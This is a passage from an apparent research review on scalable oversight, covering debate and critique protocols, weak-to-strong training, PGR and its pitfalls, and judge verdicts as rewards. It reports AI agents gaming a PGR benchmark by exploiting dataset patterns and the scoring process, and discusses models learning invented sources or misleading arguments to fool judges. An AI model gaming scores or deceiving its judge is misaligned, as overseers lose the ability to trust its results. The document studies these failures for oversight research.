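| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B (code) | 83% | 82% | 82% | 83% | 80% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B (code) | 75% | 76% | 77% | 78% | 76% | −0.2 |

The gains are statistically significant in the first three rows but not in the last two, where a true gain of 3 to 5 points could have gone undetected. Every judge with a critique also beat the deference baseline, because the strong models' own answers were right only 60–74% of the time. Beating this baseline was easier here than in a choice between answers, since the judge only had to reject a wrong answer without finding the right one.

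One critique did as well as a full debate. In the three pairs where debate helped, the judge reached the same verdict under both protocols on 94–99% of questions. For the larger Qwen pair, a critique used about 31,000 tokens (the units of text that models process) per problem, and a debate used about 60,000. Elasky and colleagues limit this finding to labelling answers that already exist. Rebuttals might still be useful when the debaters are in training.

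According to the critic-alone column, a developer could have dropped the judge in the three successful pairs and lost little accuracy, or even gained some with the larger Qwen models. The results show that a critic can make a weak judge much more accurate, but they give little evidence that the judge improves on the critic.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only if the critic labels answers better than the judge does alone and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. It is not enough for a model to be better at checking answers than at producing them, because that was true in all five pairs, including those where debate did not help.

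One of their examples shows how a critique can make checking easier. The task involved trees, in which a root node has children that may have children of their own. A node's subtree is that node and everything below it. Given two numbers, *n* and *s*, the program had to build a tree of *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*, if one exists. The strong model's program ruled out only the cases where *s* is less than *n*. But the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, which comes from attaching all the other nodes directly to the root. The root's subtree then contains *n* nodes, and each of the other *n* − 1 nodes has a subtree of one.

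Without the critic, the judge worked through the task's three sample inputs and one trivial case, found no problem and accepted the program, which failed six of ten hidden tests. In the debate, the critic pointed out the true minimum total. The judge derived it again and tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3. The smallest possible total for three nodes is 5, so no such tree exists, but the program accepted that input. The judge then rejected the program. Because the critic had found the weak point, the judge only had to check some simple arithmetic.

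In an example with gpt-oss, the critic again found the decisive case, but the judge did not check it. The critic named the input 0, for which the program printed 4 instead of the correct 1. The judge wrongly wrote that the code had a special rule for 0 and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

### Baselines weakened by prompts

The 14-point gain for the larger Qwen pair depended partly on the judge's instructions. Elasky and colleagues originally instructed the judge to work through an example, to treat the strong model's defence as biased, to name a failing input before calling a program wrong, and to lean towards "correct" if in doubt. They then removed these instructions and had the judge rule again on the same transcripts. They also repeated both versions with a stronger judge, Qwen3.5-122B.

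| Judge and prompt | Macro-F1, open consultancy | Macro-F1, debate | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 (not significant) |

The score with debate barely changes from row to row, and the gain shrinks because the baseline rises. The simpler prompt raised the original judge's score by 8.2 points under consultancy but only 1.4 under debate, so the first prompt had made debate look about twice as useful as it was. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 points as the more reliable estimate of the gain.

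They suggest that the sceptical instructions led the smaller judge to reject right answers, but their error counts do not fit this well. Under the original prompt, the judge wrongly rejected only 3.5% of the answers in consultancy, and correcting all of these errors would have raised macro-F1 to just 0.73. Most of the improvement to 0.774 must have come from rejecting more wrong answers. The instructions to find a failing input and to lean towards "correct" seem likelier causes, since both make a judge slower to reject.

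With gpt-oss-20B as the judge, the simpler prompt lowered the score under every protocol, from 0.777 to 0.753 with consultancy and from 0.787 to 0.732 with debate. Part of that drop may have come from an increase in verdicts in an unreadable format. A fair comparison would therefore use questions outside the test to choose the best prompt for each combination of judge and protocol. Researchers who tune their protocol's prompt but not the baseline's will overstate the protocol's advantage.

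Faulty ground truth can distort the comparison in the other direction. In earlier experiments by Elasky and Nakasako on BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks, judges accepted 90% of failing programs after a debate and 30% when they saw only the answer, so debate appeared to do great harm. Elasky and colleagues later traced the result to errors in the benchmark, and their audit flagged problems in 57% of its 1,140 tasks. One task described a date range that included both end dates, so 1 to 10 January should have produced ten values, but the test required nine. The judge approved programs that followed the description, and those verdicts counted as mistakes because the programs failed the test.

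### The same computing spent another way

A critique could also improve results just because it adds another model's work, so the 2023 finding by Huang and colleagues about majority voting is relevant here too. McAleese and colleagues report that models have corrected their own answers more successfully when they had extra information while revising, such as the result of running their code.

Saunders and colleagues had run into the same problem in 2022, when they used a model's critiques to improve its own summaries. The model wrote several critiques of a summary, picked the one it rated most helpful, and revised the summary. This worked about as well as writing eight new summaries and keeping the best, which took about as much computing. Writing eight revisions without a critique and keeping the best seemed to work better still. They concluded that critiques might not be competitive once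 a study controls for computing.

For judges, the evidence is more favourable. Elasky and colleagues gave some of their judges a second independent consultant, who wrote and defended a separate answer. With the larger Qwen pair, macro-F1 rose only from 0.695 to 0.717, which could be chance, and stayed far below debate's 0.833. With the smaller Qwen pair, it fell from 0.694 to 0.638. A single critique also beat ordinary consultancy on the larger pair while using fewer tokens (about 31,000 per problem versus 38,000), so extra computing alone does not explain that gain. But none of these protocols gave the lone judge several attempts and a majority vote, a comparison that is needed given Huang and colleagues' result.

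### Weak critics of strong models

The critics in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues were as capable as the model they criticised. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested much weaker critics. The strong model answers a question, the weak model comments on the answer, and the strong model revises its answer, with no judge involved. The weak model does not have to know the right answer, because a comment such as "you have overlooked a condition" may be enough.

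The main baseline is the strong model without a critique. When each method produced one final answer, the weak critic raised accuracy from 50.5% to 52.0% on graduate-level science questions and from 71.7% to 75.0% on 60 competition mathematics problems, or two more correct answers. Accuracy rose much more on IFEval, a test of following detailed instructions, from 61.6% to 72.1%.

This comparison favours critiques because each revised answer takes two calls to the strong model and each new answer takes only one. Jin and colleagues also report results for up to 16 final answers per question, counting a question as solved if any of them is right, so the two methods can be compared at an equal number of calls. Each cell in the table gives the result for new answers first and revised answers second.

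| Calls to the strong model | Science questions: new / revised | Instructions: new / revised | Mathematics: new / revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.1% / 52.0% | 68.0% / 72.1% | 81.7% / 75.0% |
| 4 | 74.8% / 66.7% | 72.3% / 79.7% | 81.7% / 81.7% |
| 8 | 81.3% / 77.3% | 75.5% / 84.6% | 83.3% / 81.7% |
| 16 | 83.8% / 86.4% | 77.8% / 88.1% | 86.7% / 85.0% |

With equal numbers of calls, critiques still help with instructions, but they beat new answers on science only at the largest budget and never on mathematics. This comparison puts critiques at an unfair disadvantage, because two calls produce two new answers but only one revised answer, so the new answers get two chances to be right. Someone would also have to recognise the right one, which a weak overseer may be unable to do. A majority vote would avoid the problem by producing a single answer from the same number of calls, but Jin and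 colleagues did not include one.

They also did not test whether the strong model would improve its answers just as much if it revised them without a critique, or after criticising itself. Another of their comparisons suggests that this matters. They found a critique that had led the strong model to spoil a right answer, and reused it for all 16 answers to the same question. On the instruction test, the share of questions solved was 88.0% with these bad critiques, 90.8% with the usual ones and 77.8% with none. About four-fifths of the gain therefore remained with the bad critiques, and much of it may come simply from a second pass over the answer. On the science questions, the bad critiques removed the whole gain, so the content clearly mattered there.

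Jin and colleagues then trained strong models to answer as they would after a useful critique, but without seeing one. On 121 held-out science questions, average accuracy rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% and ended at 39.3%. On the instruction test, it rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7%. The only baseline was the same model before training. They did not compare the method with training on the weak model's answers, which would have shown whether weak models are more useful as critics than as labellers. They also did not train a model on its own correct answers without critiques. That control is especially important because they kept a critique only if the revised answer was correct, so the improvement could have come from the ground truth or from the weak critic's advice.

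## Recovering a strong model's abilities with weak labels

In weak-to-strong training, the weak model supplies labels instead of critiques, and no judge takes part afterwards. Success depends on how well the strong model, which researchers call the student, answers new questions after training.

A student that learned to imitate its weak supervisor perfectly would score exactly the same as the supervisor, so a higher score means that it avoids some of the supervisor's mistakes. Performance gap recovered (PGR) places the student between the weak supervisor and the strong ceiling:

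PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak).

A high PGR can overstate how much the weak labels contributed, because the strong model may score nearly as well without them. Suppose the weak supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 74%, and the ceiling, reached by training on correct labels, is 80%. The student has covered 14 of the 20 points, so PGR is 0.70. But if the strong model already scores 72% when prompted with the questions, without any further training, prompting alone has a PGR of 0.60. The weak labels then added 2 of the 8 points between the prompted model and the ceiling.

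PGR does not distinguish these situations because it subtracts only the weak supervisor's score. Uplift also leaves out the deference baseline, which is the strong model's own accuracy. A developer who already has the strong model will want to know how much the labels add, which is better measured from the best score the model can reach without them.

### When the gap is small

The same change in accuracy changes PGR more when the supervisor and the ceiling are closer together. One point of accuracy changes PGR by 0.05 if the gap is 20 points, but by 0.20 if the gap is 5 points.

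In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a weak model answered each math problem ten times, and the researchers kept the problems on which its answers mostly agreed. They trained a strong model on these, had it answer the discarded problems, and added its most consistent answers to the training set. With Llama 3 models on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, PGR rose from 7% to 120% and accuracy from 75.2% to 81.5%. These figures imply that the weak model scored about 74.8% and the ceiling was about 80.4%, a gap of only 5.6 points. With 1,319 test questions, the standard error of a single accuracy score is about 1.1 points, enough to move PGR by 20 percentage points.

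A PGR of 120% means the student beat the ceiling, here by about 15 questions. In another of their experiments, on harder problems, PGR reached 134% because the student solved about 14 more of the 500 questions than the ceiling model. Margins like these could be due to chance. All four filter settings they tried on the arithmetic problems beat the ceiling, but all four were compared with the same ceiling score, which may have been low by chance.

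A student can also genuinely beat the ceiling, because the ceiling is one model's score after one kind of training, and another kind may work better. Shi, Cheng and colleagues trained their student on solutions on which repeated attempts agreed, including some written by a strong model. These may have been better training data than the official solutions. A PGR above 1 therefore suggests that the ceiling underestimated what the strong model could do.

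PGR also doesn't show how accurate the student is. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) trained the same strong model, Qwen-14B, on science questions with labels from two supervisors.

| Weak supervisor | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 64.7% | 77.9% | 93.4% | 0.46 |
| Qwen-1.8B | 83.8% | 88.1% | 93.4% | 0.45 |

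The two PGRs are almost identical, but the student trained on GPT-2 labels makes nearly twice as many mistakes. Someone deciding whether to rely on the student would need the accuracies as well as the PGR.

### The 2023 experiments

Burns and colleagues introduced PGR in 2023 using base models from the GPT-4 family, which had been trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. The largest model's original training used about ten million times as much computing as the smallest's. The researchers trained small models on correct labels to serve as weak supervisors, then trained larger models on the labels those supervisors predicted for new examples.

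"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" uses three kinds of task. The first is a set of 22 language datasets, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, converted to yes-or-no questions. The second is chess puzzles, in which the model has to find the best first move. The third is reward modelling, in which the model has to predict which of two ChatGPT replies a person would prefer. Reward modelling is the closest to real oversight, because RLHF trains assistants against this kind of model.

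| Task | PGR with plain training on weak labels | Most successful change to the method |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | A confidence loss raised the median from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 for the largest gap between supervisor and student |
| Chess | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 for some small gaps | Training a chain of models of increasing size, each on labels from the one before |
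| Reward modelling | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Training first on the text of the replies, without preferences, added 0.1 to 0.2 |

Students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every setting, even though training rewarded them for imitating those supervisors. But the results for reward modelling were weak, which led Burns and colleagues to conclude that ordinary RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

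The confidence loss produced the most striking number, and how it works helps show what the weak labels contribute. A loss is the quantity that training is meant to reduce, ordinarily a measure of how far the student's prediction is from the weak label. The confidence loss replaces the weak label with a weighted average of that label and the student's own answer, rounded to a definite yes or no. Suppose the two have equal weight, the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 70%, and the student leans towards "no". The new target is (70% + 0%)/2 = 35%, which favours "no". Even if the supervisor gave "yes" 90%, the target would be only 45%. With equal weights, the target favours the student's answer in every disagreement unless the supervisor is completely certain.

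The method thus works by giving the weak labels less influence, but it doesn't always improve the student. Burns and colleagues found that it slightly hurt smaller students. Lang and colleagues found that on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, a student trained this way on GPT-2's labels scored 62.2%, below GPT-2's own 64.9%, for a PGR of −0.11.

### Reasons to discount a high PGR

To check whether their results might mislead, Burns and colleagues compared training with few-shot prompting, which puts a few labelled examples in the prompt and leaves the model unchanged. They used seven language tasks. On many of these, the largest models prompted with five correctly labelled examples were competitive with models trained on correct labels. When the five examples had weak labels instead, the largest students did about as well as, or better than, students given plain training on weak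 labels, though training with the confidence loss usually did better than prompting. If five examples in a prompt can bring out an ability, a high PGR on the same task is less impressive.

The stopping point also mattered. With a large gap between supervisor and student, accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as the student learned its supervisor's errors. On language tasks, stopping at the best point as judged by correct labels gave a PGR 15 percentage points higher than training to the end, and 10 points higher than stopping at a point chosen with weak labels. On reward modelling, the gain was about 5 points. Burns and colleagues called using correct labels this way cheating, because an overseer without them could not do it. The same objection applies to any study that uses test scores to select its settings. Burns and colleagues also checked results against correct labels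 many times while developing their methods, although they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of these checks.

Another problem is that the strong models had read an enormous amount of human writing, which probably included discussions of many of the tested questions, so people had in effect already shown them good performance. A superhuman model's most important knowledge may not come from such examples and may be harder to bring out. Burns and colleagues offered a partial answer from computer vision. They used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to label pictures for a stronger model that had learned from images without any labels. The stronger model did much better than AlexNet, so a model can outperform its weak supervisor without earlier exposure to labels.

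Imitation could also become a bigger problem. Larger students agreed less with their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did, perhaps because one model's mistakes are hard for another to learn. Future models may be very good at predicting human mistakes because they have read so much human text, so a student with a human supervisor could copy those mistakes more faithfully than these students copied GPT-2's.

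EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, repeated the basic experiment with two models released in 2024, training Llama 3 8B on labels from Qwen1.5 0.5B. It excluded four of its 25 datasets because the supervisor, the student and the ceiling were all nearly perfect, which made the denominator of PGR close to zero. PGR was positive on the other 21.

The improvements were harder to reproduce. The confidence loss beat the ordinary one on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.135), and EleutherAI noted that the loss had also had little effect on models of this size in 2023. Training a second student on the first one's labels did not help consistently, nor did discarding the labels that conflicted most with patterns inside the strong model. EleutherAI suggested that plain training might already bring out nearly everything the model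 knew about these tasks. The replication confirms that students outperform their supervisors, but EleutherAI's post includes no prompting baseline, so it does not show how much the students needed the supervisors' labels.

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supports the idea that the student's advantage comes from what it learned before it saw any weak labels. The researchers took 154 snapshots of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, saved as the models learned from general text, and trained each one on preference labels from a model with about a billion parameters. The early snapshots failed to outperform their supervisor. Later ones succeeded, and performance then levelled off. The best-performing snapshots also tended to be those where a simple classifier could already read the right answer from the model's internal state. Training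 on weak labels seems to have drawn on knowledge the models already had, which makes it more important to test whether a simpler method could have done the same.

### PGR as a target

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reported an experiment at Anthropic in which AI agents tried to raise PGR. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, and the main task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, at a cost of about $18,000. They proposed methods, ran experiments and shared results with each other, and their best method reached a PGR of 0.97.

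The researchers used fairer baselines than most weak-to-strong studies. Besides two forms of training on weak labels and a method that trained the student to write critiques, they tested a heavily optimised prompt and a form of training without labels. Most of these five baselines reached a PGR of only about 0.2, so simply prompting the student would not have recovered most of the gap.

But the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so some of the 0.97 may come from choosing methods that happened to suit the test questions. Performance on other tasks is better evidence. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method reached 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, still twice the human-tuned result. Another leading method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. Wen and colleagues explain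 that it relied on the student's untrained answers, which were much weaker for code.

They also tried one of the agents' top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved accuracy on helpfulness preferences by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's announcement describes this method as the most effective, but its PGR on the small models was 0.78, and another method reached 0.97. The method asks the untrained strong model which reply it prefers, estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong, and combines the two into a corrected label. On the production data, the strong model's own preferences were too faint to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of asking for those preferences was too simple and that a better technique might work. The other methods might still work in production, but no production result yet supports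 the high scores.

The agents also raised their scores in ways that did not use the weak labels. Some exploited patterns in the datasets that predicted the correct answers. Others exploited the scoring process or found the answers to coding questions without using either model. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries, but none of the researchers had predicted the methods, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict.

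These shortcuts count towards PGR because the score depends only on the student's final accuracy. Testing on harder or differently collected questions of the same kind did not reliably expose them, since some methods that exploited dataset patterns in mathematics and code kept their high scores. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing on entirely new datasets. Repeating the training with the weak labels shuffled would be another useful check. If a method scores just as well with shuffled labels, its accuracy does not come from the information in the weak labels.

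A research field that compares methods by PGR has the same problem as AI agents, because it also tries many ideas and keeps the ones that score well, only more slowly. Nobody can calculate PGR for tasks that have no answer key. EleutherAI argued that a student's good generalisation still has to be verified with something more reliable than ordinary human supervision. An overseer would have to choose a method on tasks with known answers and trust it on tasks without them, so how well a method transfers to new tasks is more informative than the highest PGR on any one task.

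### Training with no labels at all

The most serious challenge to weak-to-strong training comes from baselines that use no outside labels. The simplest is prompting. Another is unsupervised elicitation, which has a base model label examples and then trains it on its own labels.

The best-known version is internal coherence maximisation (ICM), from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025). ICM looks for a set of labels in which each label is predictable from the others and no two contradict each other. For example, two solutions to the same problem cannot both be labelled correct if they give different answers. In the version for large datasets, the base model labels everything and the algorithm resolves contradictions. The algorithm then divides the examples into groups, trains a model on all but one group, and uses that model to relabel the group left out. It does this for every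 group, merges the new labels, and repeats the process.

Anthropic reported that this approach turned the Haiku 3.5 base model into a chat assistant that outperformed one trained similarly but with human supervision. Human preference labels are the weak labels that developers use in practice, so this is a direct case of training without labels outperforming training with weak labels.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It defines coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's behaviours under the pretrained model, and treats ICM, some forms of debate and repeated self-labelling as ways to increase it. In this theory, self-improvement succeeds when the pretrained model closely approximates the process that produced the data. Self-improvement should therefore work on tasks whose correct answers fit well with what the model has read,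 but the theory gives less reassurance on tasks where human writing is consistently wrong.

*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, tested how much of ICM's success simpler methods could match on the same datasets, using Llama 3.1 models. One method puts a few examples in the prompt and randomly labels half of them true and half false. Another uses the model's own predictions as examples for its next round of predictions and removes contradictions. For each method, the table gives the share it recovered of the gap between the model's performance without labels or training and its performance with correct labels.

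| Labels used | Gap recovered by prompting | Gap recovered by training |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| The model's own predictions, without contradictions | 83–100% | 91–99% |

These percentages use the untrained strong model as the lower baseline instead of a weak supervisor, so they are not PGRs. This makes the random-label result more surprising. Random labels carry no information about which answers are right, so the examples must have helped by showing the model what kind of question to expect and how to reply. Examples with weak labels would help in the same way, and researchers who ran a weak-to-strong study without a random-label control would credit that help to the supervisor.

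The lower baseline can depend on small details. On a dataset about the gender of blog authors, the base model in the ICM paper scored about 65% without examples and 80% with correctly labelled ones. Shrivastava and colleagues measured about 75% and 78%, and thought a difference in the prompts might partly explain the discrepancy. A method that scored 76% would have recovered 73% of the gap between the ICM paper's two scores, but only a third of the gap between Shrivastava and colleagues' scores.

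They also had trouble reproducing ICM. On one dataset, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46% before it had labelled 256 examples. An overseer without correct labels could not have known when to stop. Burns and colleagues had the same problem with weak labels.

As the training set grew from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, accuracy with correct labels rose by around 10 points. Methods that trained without labels improved by less or not at all, and some fell to little better than guessing. Shrivastava and colleagues think the larger training runs gave the model new abilities instead of bringing out ones it already had.

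This also complicates the strong ceiling. Burns and colleagues intended it to represent everything the strong model knows, but with enough correct labels it also includes what the model learned from them. A method that only elicits existing knowledge could not then close the whole gap. A study with a small training set would tend to report a higher PGR than one with a large set, even if its method was no better. For the same reason, EleutherAI could be right to suspect that its students had little left to reveal, even though they scored below the ceiling.

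### What weak labels can add

The results so far give strong evidence that students can outperform their weak supervisors, but much less evidence that training on weak labels works better than using no labels. Whether the labels help probably depends on whether the strong model can work out what people want from the questions alone. "Is this sum correct?" needs no further explanation, but a request to choose the better reply could mean the more accurate, the more polite or the more popular one, and labels can show which is meant.

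*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) defines a worthwhile test as one where neither the weak labels nor the untrained strong model is enough, even with unlimited data, so a successful method must combine them. In a small experiment, the researchers tried to teach GPT-4o-mini to adopt a persona, using answers written by weaker models. Those answers showed which persona to adopt but were less accurate than GPT-4o-mini's own. The researchers compared three ways to use the weak answers.

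| Use of the weak answers | Accuracy | Persona |
|---|---|---|
| Train the strong model on them directly | Fell | – |
| Have the strong model write improved versions, then train on those | Held up | Only partly adopted |
| Use them to identify the right persona, then train on the strong model's own answers in that persona | Held up | Adopted |

The third method used the weak answers only to indicate the desired behaviour. Somerstep and colleagues also prove that, in their mathematical model, the first two methods leave an error that no amount of extra data removes. They describe the third as idealised and perhaps impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. In their replication of an earlier experiment on school arithmetic, training GPT-3.5-Turbo on weak models' answers did not improve its reasoning.

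In Anthropic's 2026 study, one of the agents' methods used weak labels partly in this way and reached a PGR of 0.93. It searched the student's internal state for a direction that separated true statements from false ones. The search needed no labels, but it could not determine which end of the direction meant "true", so the method chose the end that agreed with the weak labels more often. A supervisor only somewhat better than chance can make that choice reliably if it labels enough examples. The method then used the labels in training too, so its score does not show how well it would have done if it had used them only to choose the end.

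Burns and colleagues provide a more direct comparison. They used correct labels to fit a simple classifier to the strong model's internal state, and it got 72% of answers right. When they first trained the strong model on weak labels, the same kind of classifier got 78% right, compared with 82% for full training on correct labels. Training on weak labels therefore made the correct answers easier to find inside the model. But fitting the classifier still required correct labels, and training on random labels might have produced some of the same effect.

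Lang and colleagues' 2026 method uses a classifier to estimate whether the strong model can answer each question correctly. If it probably can, its own answer becomes the label. Otherwise, the method uses the weak label, adjusted towards those of similar questions. With Qwen-1.8B as the supervisor, this raised accuracy on the science questions to 90.6%, compared with 88.1% for plain training on weak labels and 89.6% for the best alternative. This suggests that weak labels do some harm on questions the strong model can already answer correctly. But the main comparison omits a student trained only on the strong model's own labels, so the value of the remaining weak labels is unknown. The classifier was also trained on correct answers to other datasets, which gives the method some help that plain weak-to-strong training lacks.

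A cleaner experiment would train the same strong model on the same examples four times, with correct labels, weak labels, shuffled weak labels and its own labels. The experimenter would tune each version equally hard on other datasets. The experiment would be most informative on a task where popular belief is wrong or where people want something the model would not assume. Shrivastava and colleagues expect label-free methods to have trouble with consistent and prominent human errors. A weak supervisor could help there only by avoiding at least some of those errors.

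### Better labels through debate

If weak labels are too inaccurate, an overseer can try to improve them before training. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) describes a way to do this with debate. For each proposed answer to a science question, one model argues that it is right and another that it is wrong. After several rounds, the weak model reads both sides' final explanations and labels the answer. The strong student then learns from these labels.

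Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, also used debate earlier, while training the weak model. They gave it arguments from strong debaters as context, and combined several weak models because a single one struggled to make full use of long arguments. They report better results on the language tasks from the 2023 study, and conclude that debate can help a weak model extract trustworthy information from an untrustworthy strong one.

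When debate improves the weak supervisor, PGR depends on whether the supervisor's score is taken with or without debate. In the earlier example, the weak supervisor scored 60%, the ordinary student scored 74% and the ceiling was 80%. Suppose that debate raises the supervisor's accuracy to 68% and that a student trained on the improved labels scores 76%. PGR is 0.80 using the supervisor's score without debate, but 0.67 using its score with debate. The second figure is lower than the original 0.70, although the student is better. Comparing the two students' accuracies avoids this problem and shows a 2-point gain from debate.

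Even those 2 points might not come from the debate itself. The debaters' arguments bring the strong model's knowledge into the labels, but using the strong model's answers as labels would do this more directly. In the example, those answers were right 72% of the time, so the debate labels would have been less accurate than the strong model's own. Debate could still be worthwhile if the strong model was likely to mislead, because its own labels would then contain the errors that the overseer most needed to remove. To show this, a study would have to include a strong model that sometimes gives false answers on purpose, and test whether a student trained on the debate labels gives fewer of those false answers than a student trained on the strong model's labels.

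## Producing a useful training signal

Labels from a debate can be less accurate than the strong model's own answers and still be better for training, if they leave out errors that the model would otherwise repeat. The same applies when developers use a judge's verdicts as rewards. A protocol gives a useful training signal if honest, correct answers receive a higher reward than any other answer the model could give, and if this stays true as the model learns what the judge accepts.

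Most experiments measure how accurately a judge rates a model that is not in training. A developer needs five further premises to conclude from a good score that training on the same verdicts would work.

| Premise | Example of how it could fail |
|---|---|
| The judge's accuracy comes from telling right answers from wrong ones | The judge accepts everything, and most answers happen to be right |
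| On each question, the right answer earns more than any wrong answer the model could give | The judge always believes answers that cite a source, even an invented one |
| This remains true as training changes the model | The model learns to write arguments that the judge has never seen and cannot resist |
| Training finds the behaviour that earns the most | The model never tries the honest answer, so it never gets the reward for it |
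| The model behaves the same way on tasks nobody can check | The model is honest about mathematics but not about its own research |

### Reading verdicts as rewards

In the earlier example, a strong model answered 1,000 questions and got 880 right. Suppose an answer earns a reward of 1 if the judge accepts it and 0 if the judge rejects it. A judge who always trusts the model gives the right verdict 88% of the time, but the model gets a reward of 1 whatever it writes, so it learns nothing.

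Under the protocol, the judge's verdicts were only 85.2% accurate. The judge accepted 792 right answers and 60 wrong ones, so 93% of the 852 answers that earned a reward were right. (The number of correct verdicts was also 852, but only because the judge caught exactly half of the wrong answers.)

| | Always trusting the model | The protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the verdicts | 88% | 85.2% |
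| Answers that earn a reward | 1,000 | 852 |
| Share of those answers that are right | 88% | 93% |
| Average reward for a right answer | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Average reward for a wrong answer | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Average gain from being right | 0 | 0.40 |

The last row matters most for training. The 93% looks impressive partly because the model was usually right to begin with.

Elasky and colleagues' results for the larger Qwen models can be read in the same way. The judge accepted 95% of right answers with both open consultancy and debate, but it accepted 61% of wrong answers with consultancy and only 33% with debate. The average gain from being right therefore rose from 0.34 to 0.62, although accuracy rose by only 7.4 points. These figures come from the prompt that made consultancy look weaker than it was, so the true improvement is probably smaller.

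An average gain can also hide an incentive to lie. Suppose that all 60 wrong answers the judge accepted in the example cited an invented source, while the 60 it rejected were ordinary mistakes. Answers with an invented source would then earn 1.00 every time, while right answers earn 0.90 on average. Training would push the model towards inventing sources, even though wrong answers as a whole earn much less than right ones. The developer could not detect this problem from the table above.

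### Why the two kinds of mistake cost different amounts

Elasky and colleagues consider it worse for a judge to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one. The average gain from being right does not reflect this, because accepting 10% more of the wrong answers lowers it exactly as much as rejecting 10% more of the right ones.

The difference appears because the model can try many kinds of misleading argument. Suppose there are 100 kinds, and each has an independent 5% chance of being one the judge always believes. The chance that at least one of them works is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. A judge who rejects 95% of the misleading arguments in a test could therefore still be easy to exploit, because training will make the successful kind more common.

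A trick that fools the judge may also work on more questions than a mathematical skill does. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems in 2026, the rewards it earned from an AI judge carried over to new problems better than those it earned for matching reference answers. They think a judge's weaknesses may be much the same on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific.

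Rejecting right answers still does harm, though. Many reinforcement learning methods compare each reward with the average. In the example the average is 0.852, so a reward of 0 for a right answer is well below average, and the model becomes less likely to give that answer again. If the judge's mistakes are random, the right answers the judge accepts outweigh this effect. But a judge that believes a popular misconception will reject the truth and accept the misconception every time, and the model will learn the misconception.

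### Comparing an honest agent with a dishonest one

Sudhir and colleagues proposed measuring the reward for honesty directly, with what they call the agent score difference. The experimenter runs a protocol twice on the same question. In one run the AI agent argues for the true answer, and the judge ends up believing it with probability *p*(true). In the other run the agent argues for the false answer, and the judge believes that with probability *p*(false). The score difference is

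log *p*(true) − log *p*(false).

If the judge gives the honest agent's answer an 80% chance and the dishonest agent's answer a 60% chance, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. The two probabilities can add up to more than 1 because they come from separate conversations. OpenTrust, the mock protocol in which the judge always believes the agent, scores 0 because its judge gives both answers a 100% chance.

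The score difference also matches the choice a model makes in training, because it compares different answers to the same question. In the 1,000-question example, the average rewards for right and wrong answers came from different questions, and the wrong answers were probably on harder ones.

When two copies of a model debate and argue simultaneously, both runs produce the same transcript, so the score difference is another way to express the judge's accuracy. This is not true of consultancy. Sudhir and colleagues therefore think earlier studies were wrong to compare debate with consultancy on judge accuracy.

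They tried the measure on 100 school arithmetic problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and three stronger models as agents. For these results they replaced the logarithm with a Brier score, which is based on squared errors, so the differences lie between −2 and 2.

| Protocol | Kind of training it imitates | Score difference |
|---|---|---|
| The judge answers alone, and the agent earns more for agreeing | Supervised learning from the judge's answers | 1.24 |
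| The agent makes one argument | RLHF | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, in which the judge can also ask questions | – | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Debate | – | 1.37 to 1.42 |

Debate scored highest in all four versions that Sudhir and colleagues tried. But the judge alone already provided most of the incentive, and debate added less than 0.2. To estimate the effect on behaviour, they assume that the agent tells the truth with probability *e*^*d*/(1 + *e*^*d*), where *d* is the score difference. The agent would then be truthful 77% of the time at a difference of 1.24 and 81% at 1.42. For the weakest form of consultancy, the figure is 57%.

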